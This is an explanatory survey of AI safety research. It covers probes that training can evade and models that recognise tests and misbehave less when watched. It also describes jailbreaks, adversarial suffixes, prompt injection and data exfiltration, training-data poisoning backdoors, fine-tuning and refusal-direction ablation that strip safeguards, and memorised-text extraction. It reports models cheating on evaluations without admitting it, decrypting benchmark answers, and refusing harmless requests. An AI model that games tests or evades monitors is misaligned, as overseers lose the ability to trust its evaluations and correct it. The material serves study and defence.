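Anthropic corrected some of the training problems that this monitoring uncovered, but it never used the features as a direct training signal. There is a good reason for this restraint, and a model with only two numbers in its activation is enough to show it. Suppose that the activation is $h = (1, 0)$ when the model is about to deceive someone. A probe reads $w \cdot h$ with $w = (1, 0)$, and later layers produce the deception in proportion to $v \cdot h$ with $v = (1, 1)$. Both values are 1. Now the developer penalises the model whenever the probe's reading is high, and training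 moves the activation to $(0, 1)$:

$$w \cdot h = 0, \qquad v \cdot h = 1$$

The probe's output is now zero, and the model deceives as much as before. Training could instead have removed the deception by moving the activation to $(0, 0)$, but $(0, 1)$ gets a better total score if deception earns reward elsewhere in training. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so the concept can move to far more directions that the probe doesn't measure, or to another layer. Developers could train a new probe, but they would need fresh examples of deception, and they may have been relying on the old probe to find them.

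How often this happens depends on the training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector when labelling answers for a model's later training. With one reinforcement learning method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough. A developer who uses a probe in training would be wise to reserve another for auditing.

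A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing.

### When a model suspects a test

All these audits assume that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Let $q$ be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, $a$ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and $b$ its rate when it suspects nothing. A developer will measure

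$$\text{rate in tests} = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b$$

while the rate among real users will be close to $b$. In testing by the AI Security Institute, which IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If such a model misbehaved in 1% of cases when it suspected nothing and never when it suspected a test, its measured rate would be 0.2%, a fifth of the true one.

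Models have internally represented the difference between tests and real use for some time. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from real ones. Recognising a test can also make measurements of ability unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

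Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so. In Anthropic's automated audits, another model plays the user and sets up situations that might lead to misbehaviour. Researchers ran the verbaliser just before each of Mythos Preview's replies and checked the descriptions for signs of this suspicion. They left out scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring.

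| Sign of suspicion | Share of the model's turns in audits |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Present, mostly unvoiced | 7.6% |

In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, while the verbaliser described the conversation as a safety evaluation. For comparison, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions inside the company and found unvoiced suspicion of being tested in only seven. Those sessions were less dramatic than the audits, so they may understate how often the model wrongly suspects a test when a real user asks for something alarming.

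These figures come from the verbaliser. Anthropic also built a probe for awareness of tests, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

### Suppressing the suspicion

How often a model suspects a test is $q$, but the size of the error also depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. To estimate that gap, Anthropic tried to make an early version of Mythos Preview less suspicious and repeated the audits. The researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one describing an agent that recognises a test and the other a similar situation in which it doesn't. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a direction, then pushed the model's activations the opposite way at every layer.

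They did the same with directions for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed. They set the strength of the push to about the highest level that did not garble the output. Because any interference might change a model's behaviour, they also tried directions from harmless pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppressing the model's suspicion with any of the three suspicion-related directions made it mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its suspicion suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without interference.

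This is reassuring evidence against a large hidden difference, but Anthropic used an early version of the model, and the intervention may have left some of the suspicion in place. A direction for "this is a test" could also include general wariness, since tests are full of suspicious requests. Suppressing it might then make the model less wary of harmful requests, which would fit the finding that misuse rose most. In that case, the extra misbehaviour would not show how the model treats real users.

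*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes earlier experiments with similar results. In them, removing a model's awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

### The newest models

Suspicion has become more common since Mythos Preview. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, again one model with two sets of safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness of a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was:

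| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This figure can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns. It is also meant to capture something stronger, because a score of 6 requires the awareness to be connected to a choice the model makes. But the score doesn't show whether the awareness made that choice better or worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2, and readers of the test results need that number most.

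OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Based on its pre-release tests of models, the AI Security Institute warned in December that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

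Some early evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of cheating attempts from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but developers could easily repeat the experiment on a large scale.

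### From readings to a release decision

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, not because of the internal evidence. Anthropic's researchers judged the model the best-aligned they had trained. But Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic also thought it probably carried the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

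Anthropic's broader case for safety also relies on what its models can't yet do. A model could misbehave so rarely that no test would catch it. To test whether Mythos Preview could do this, researchers told it to take a harmless action in 1% of coding tasks. It should have taken the action about 40 times in 4,000 attempts on varied tasks, but it never did. It usually reasoned that 1% was very unlikely and decided against the action.

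Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the whole argument as a series of claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment has very probably not gone unnoticed. This second claim rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the alignment assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

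An alignment assessment is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, and this may already be true of some models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Opus 4.6 and found them so aware of tests that it did not expect to learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection and using the result to decide how far to trust an alignment assessment. By that standard, a clean assessment of Mythos 5.2 should count for less than the same result for an older model.

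In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found stronger covert abilities in Mythos 5.2 and accepted that this weakened two of its main claims, but still concluded on other grounds that the risk is low. He tentatively agrees. But he worries that a developer who describes each model only by how it differs from the last one can make many small concessions and still keep an argument it should have abandoned.

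Two months earlier, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited its models' behaviour in recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

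## What ways are there to attack an aligned model?

Attackers try to create new faults in a model or bring out the ones left by training, which auditors also look for. Their options depend on what they control.

| The attacker controls | Usual name of the attack | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Jailbreak | Harmful help, or text the model memorised in training |
| Material the model reads, such as a web page | Prompt injection | Actions the user didn't ask for, or the user's private data |
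| Some of the training data | Poisoning, often to plant a backdoor | Bad behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger |
| The weights | Fine-tuning or editing | A model that no longer refuses |

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. Shayegani and colleagues give the example of a dishonest seller who makes a web browser's shopping assistant more likely to recommend a product by hiding text in the product's page. Carlini and colleagues note that a jailbreak doesn't need to be stealthy, but an attack on an honest user may have to meet stricter conditions.

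Some attacks fit two rows of the table. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a commercial model through the developer's website changes the weights without seeing them.

### Rewording a request

People found the first jailbreaks by hand. In some early attacks on ChatGPT, the user claimed to be a safety researcher who needed samples of things a chatbot should never write. Other users asked for a story, told the model to play a character with no rules, or claimed the matter was urgent. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) notes that effective prompts often combine several of these strategies.

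Handmade jailbreaks take ingenuity to write and are often unreliable, so researchers looked for ways to automate the work.

### Searching for a string that works

Attacks were easier to automate with images than with text. A model that accepts images uses an encoder to turn them into vectors like those of text tokens. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with white-box access can adjust an image gradually until the model produces a harmful reply. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used altered images to make open models produce abusive text.

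The same study's two text attacks, which mostly failed, could change up to 30 tokens. The better one succeeded in up to 84% of cases against GPT-2, which had no safety training, but in at most 8% against Vicuna, an aligned model. Carlini and colleagues suspected that a stronger text attack would work.

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented one. Their attack adds a short string of tokens, usually meaningless to a human reader, to the end of a harmful request. The search for this string aims only for a reply that opens by agreeing to the request, because a model that has started to agree will usually go on to comply. If $s$ is the string, the search tries to minimise

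$$L(s) = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{request},\, s)$$

Unlike a pixel, a token can't change by a tiny amount. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. There are about 640,000 ways to replace a single token in one of these strings.

At each step, the search uses white-box access to compute the gradient, which gives an estimate of how much every possible replacement would lower $L$. It shortlists the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, 5,120 in total. It then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to find the true value of $L$, and keeps the best. These runs are necessary because the gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The search takes 500 steps, so finding one string requires

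$$500 \times 512 = 256{,}000 \text{ evaluations}$$

The search can also fit a single string to many requests by adding up their losses. Zou and colleagues fitted a string to 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. The string worked on 98% of the new requests against Vicuna and on 84% against a Llama 2 chat model. AutoPrompt, an older method that considers only one position at each step, succeeded on 35% against Llama 2 with the same number of evaluations.

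Some strings also worked on models whose weights the researchers did not have. Zou and colleagues fitted strings to the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then sent them to commercial models together with 388 harmful requests.

| Target | Request alone | With one string | With any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
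| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as successful if at least one string worked. The attack also had more chances to succeed against Google's PaLM 2, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of them complied. Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, which may explain why the strings transferred so well to GPT-3.5. Longer searches sometimes produced strings that worked less well on other models, because they fitted the original models too closely.

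### Models that attack other models

Developers can often block such strings with a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Attackers have therefore moved towards fluent language, which another model can write. *AB jailbreaking* describes a hybrid attack in which one model rewords each harmful request in several ways and a search then adds an optimised string. In tests on five older open models with 7 billion weights each, the attack succeeded on 93% of requests on average, although only about 56% of the individual versions worked.

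In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Nature Communications, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver attacked models through conversation instead of adversarial strings. They told each of four reasoning models to get a target model to fulfil a harmful request in a ten-turn conversation. The attacking model planned its approach in text that the target couldn't see. It usually began with harmless questions and gradually asked for more. The researchers used 70 requests and nine target models, and graded every reply for harm, with 5 as the top score.

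The study reports a success rate of 97%. This means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. The rates for individual targets varied enormously:

| Target | Requests that drew a top-scoring reply from any attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

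The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, partly because it tended to tell the target what it was planning. It also sometimes lost track of its task and began trying to prevent the jailbreak.

The conversations made a difference. When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to only about 4% of them. They also tried DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a sample of requests. Only 4 of the 900 replies (0.4%) reached the top score, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% in the main experiment, depending on the subject. This suggests that reasoning helps an attacker, but it is a single comparison with one weaker model.

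The attacking models relied mostly on flattery and on claims that the request was for education or research. The researchers had suggested most of these tactics in their instructions, so the study is weak evidence that models would come up with them on their own. But it does show that a person no longer needs much skill or any access to the target's weights to attack a model, since a capable model and a single set of instructions can be enough.

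### Long prompts and literary forms

An attacker can also fake a conversation inside one long prompt. In 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, in which the prompt contains invented exchanges where an assistant complies with other harmful requests. The attack worked more often as the number of exchanges rose into the hundreds, so it became more of a threat when developers allowed longer prompts.

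Longer reasoning can create a similar vulnerability. Fortune (2025) reported on an attack called Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which hides a harmful command in a model's reasoning steps. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests.

Other attacks change the form of the request. Bisconti and colleagues first rewrote harmful requests as poems, which worked 62% of the time across 25 models. They then wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories with harmful procedures embedded in them and asked 26 models to analyse the plots, so that a model could spell out the procedure as if it were interpreting fiction. The reported success rate was 71.3% overall and ranged from about a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max. Each attack was a single message, not tailored to the target model.

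These figures probably overstate the danger. One table in the paper lists 71.3% as the rate for the ten most successful stories, so the average for all 40 may be lower. The stories also contained part of the harmful procedure, and a model that only repeats that part gives the attacker no new information. The results are more useful as evidence that refusals depend on the form of a request as well as its content. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on manipulation but only about half the time on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, perhaps because developers train refusals more heavily on those weapons.

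### Why models mistake data for instructions

SQL injection is a similar attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's data, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no separation between instructions and data because they receive both as one sequence of tokens. He describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If a candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it, the model may obey. He thinks there may never be a complete fix.

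Developers try to create a boundary by using special tokens to label text as coming from the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool. The instruction hierarchy builds on these labels. Under it, the model should treat a web page, for example, as information and not follow instructions in it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested whether models keep track of these labels in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They took passages of web text, put each one under five different labels, and trained linear probes to identify the label from a model's activations. The text was the same under every label, so the probes could learn only the label's effect. They then labelled an entire conversation as the user's and ran the probes on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For passages written in the style of the model's reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the text was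 the model's own reasoning and only 2% that it was the user's. Removing the labels made almost no difference.

The probes' readings also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes found the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% of the time when they found the most.

Ye and colleagues also designed an attack that adds text imitating the target's own reasoning. They hid instructions in a web page that an agent had been asked to summarise. Ordinary instructions made most of the models upload a secret file in at most 2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% for every model.

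In a test on chat requests, rewriting the imitation reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument lowered the success rate from 61% to 10%. The new version might also have been less persuasive, but persuasiveness seems to have mattered little, since absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

### What an injected instruction can do

A chatbot that can only write text may give a misleading answer after a prompt injection. An agent, a model that can use tools, may also act on the injected instruction. David C advises developers to assume the attacker could do anything the tools allow. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can send money is therefore a much greater risk than one that can only sort messages.

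*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios. In one, an assistant was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing email and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In others, an agent was fixing a bug while the attacker tried to make it add a security hole to the code.

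Users often read only an agent's final reply, so in most of the scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and also left any sign of it out of that reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the percentages count every attempt, including early drafts, so they understate a persistent attacker's chances. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that participants were not running out of ideas. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several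 families of models.

Security researchers have also demonstrated prompt injection in commercial products. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT. OpenAI runs each account's code in a separate container, but every container could store data in the same internal service. An attacker could leave instructions there and send the victim a prompt or shared conversation that directed ChatGPT to read them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched messages from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed them to the attacker while answering the victim's question normally. OpenAI has since closed this route.

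Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools to target AI agents in this way.

### Poisoning the training data

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, where an attacker can publish or edit pages. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need an impractical number of documents to attack them.

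Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

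The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models but only 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this share, the largest models would have needed about 5,400 documents. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the greater amount of clean text.

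The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor was more dangerous. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

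It is less clear whether 250 web pages could seriously harm a current chatbot. The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch were far smaller than today's leading models, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The results still suggest that developers can't rely on the volume of their training data to dilute an attack.

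### Retraining a model to comply

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it further. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that fine-tuning on a single prompt was enough to undo the safety training of 15 open-weight models. The researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that developers commonly use to make models more helpful and better behaved, but changed what it rewarded. The model wrote several answers to a harmful prompt, and another model gave the highest scores to those that carried out the request most directly and in the most usable detail. One prompt can supply many training examples because the model writes new answers to it in each round.

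The prompt was fairly mild and did not mention violence or illegal activity, but gpt-oss-20b still became more willing to help with harmful requests in every category of a standard safety test. This suggests that many refusals depend on something shared, rather than being learned separately for each kind of request. The models tested had at most about 20 billion weights, so the result might not hold for the largest open models.

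An attacker can make an aligned model less safe by fine-tuning it without any harmful prompts. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, fine-tuned 16 models on harmless questions and answers, with a refusal phrase added to the start of each answer. They wanted to break the link between starting to refuse and actually refusing. Safety scores fell substantially in every model family they tested, including Gemini and GPT models whose weights are not public. Fine-tuning on harmless answers alone, or with random phrases in place of the refusals, could not account for the drop.

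This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a company could check the training data for harmful content and find none. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, so Microsoft recommends repeating safety tests after any further training. Nobody can make users of open-weight models run such tests, and one person who removes a model's refusals can publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

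### Recovering text from the training data

The extraction of private data, which Shen and colleagues list among the attacks on aligned models, is possible because a model may memorise passages during pretraining, particularly ones that occur many times. An attacker can try to extract them by giving the model the start of a passage and letting it continue. The probability that it reproduces the next $n$ tokens exactly is

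$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

To have an even chance of reproducing 50 tokens, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. It would very rarely assign such high probabilities to text it had not memorised, except for lists and other predictable material.

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of passages of training data from GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. Alignment training makes such passages harder to extract but doesn't necessarily remove them. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages.

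In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they could extract most of the first Harry Potter novel from some commercial models by repeatedly asking them to continue the text. They recovered about 77% of it, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost 96% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% before refusing to continue. The team used different settings for each model, so these figures are not a fair ranking.

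A famous novel is an unusually easy target, because copies and quotations are all over the web and the attacker already knows how it begins. The experiment shows that a model's refusals can conceal a large amount of memorised text, but it gives little idea of how often an attacker could recover a private address that appeared in the training data only once.

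## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak works?

A jailbreak usually draws out knowledge that the model already had but refused to share, because safety training leaves much of that knowledge in place. Jailbreaks range from meaningless strings to flattery, and the first attempt to explain them together focused on how developers train models.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, an attacker may tell the model to open its reply with a cheerful, harmless phrase. The model's training favours following a harmless instruction, and once the reply begins with that phrase, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

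The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-4, for example, had learned to read base64, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests in that form, if any.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks around both explanations and tried them on 32 harmful requests, most of them taken or adapted from the developers' safety tests. Base64 attacks worked on 34% of the requests against GPT-4 and 38% against Claude v1.3. They worked on only 3% against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it mostly couldn't decode the text. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

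Asking GPT-4 to start its answer with the cheerful opening worked on 22% of the requests. Asking for "Hello!" instead worked on 6%, not much above the 3% that worked with no attack. Combining several techniques worked on 94%. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed against it, but at least one other attack worked on each of the 32 requests.

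Researchers still use these explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second by combining techniques that a model can resist individually. But Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, so their evidence was indirect. Their explanations help predict which attacks will work but don't show what changes inside the network.

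### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what differs inside a model when it is about to refuse rather than help. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other, as in the simple detection method from *AxBench*. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They tested the candidates on separate instructions and chose the one, $r$, that controlled refusals best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

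The researchers tested 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of every activation that lay along $r$, the models refused far less often and wrote harmful answers. Adding $r$ at a single layer made them refuse more often, even when a request was harmless. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

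A direction that tracked harm without influencing the reply would have failed both tests.

The finding also helps attackers, because anyone who holds a model's weights can make the removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues estimated that this would cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. The method needs no examples of harmful answers, unlike most fine-tuning attacks, and does little damage to the model's other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 79.9 to 79.8. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 2.3 points, and every other model tested did worse on it too. The researchers argued that publishing the method added little risk because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

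Removing the direction did not always stop refusals. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt, compared with 79.9% without it. The prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain the difference.

Arditi and colleagues also examined one of the optimised strings that attackers add to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests normally produced strong activation along the refusal direction, and adding a random string of the same length left it high. The adversarial string lowered it to about the level of a harmless request. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string, so they copied less information about the harmful content. This mechanism is plausible, but the researchers studied only one string in one small model.

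They also warn that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does. It might represent harm or danger, and the refusal might follow from that.

### How many directions does refusal use?

Averaging produces a single direction even if the model has others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for more directions that cause refusals when added, and that prevent refusals when removed without changing answers to harmless requests.

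They found whole families of such directions. Each family is a cone, which contains every combination

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i\, b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of a few basis directions $b_i$ at right angles to one another. The Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although directions drawn from the larger cones tended to work less well.

Directions at right angles may still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one in an early layer changes the input to later layers, whose nonlinear steps may then produce less of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect, so they added a stricter requirement that removing either direction must barely change how strongly the other is present at every layer. Several directions met it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together prevented refusals more effectively than removing the direction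 found by averaging. If they had all been versions of one mechanism, removing more of them should have made little difference.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

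Removing directions showed a clearer difference. Without the safety direction, the model largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Sparse autoencoders revealed a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with more specialised ones. The single direction is thus a very effective way to control refusal, but too simple a description of how refusal works. A shared core would also help explain why Microsoft could weaken refusals in every category by fine-tuning on one mild prompt.

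Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured an activation direction for each and found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Attacks based on persuasion sometimes also reversed the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some attacks succeed by exploiting this difference. If so, a jailbreak can work either by changing how the network represents the request or by preventing that representation from leading to a refusal.

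### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

The link is weak partly because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is

$$p(\text{answer}) = p(\text{first token}) \times p(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

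Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 but doesn't change the probability of the rest given that token. The whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, and the model looks safe in tests. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the rest is as likely as it was before training.

To measure how deep the training went, the researchers compared aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the pretrained models they came from. They gave both versions 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written. At each position $k$ in the answer, they calculated how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

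$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{p_{\text{pretrained}}(v)}$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero if the predictions are identical. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

In a second experiment, the pretrained Llama 2, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%, because the model had learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve good results by making a few opening phrases more likely.

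Neither of the usual training methods gives the model much reason to learn to refuse once it has started a harmful reply. People who write example answers don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

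Attackers can exploit this by writing the start of the reply themselves. Anyone running an open model can do so, and some commercial services have allowed it too. Searches for adversarial strings that aim to make the model begin by agreeing exploit the same weakness. So does fine-tuning on harmful examples, which changes the first few tokens of the reply most. After six training steps on such examples, the attack success rate against Llama 2 rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

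Qi and colleagues tried to make Llama 2's alignment deeper by training it on 256 of what they call recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer (up to 100 tokens) and then an abrupt refusal. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions so that it would stay useful.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
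| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying how the program picks each token | 54.9% | 11.3% |

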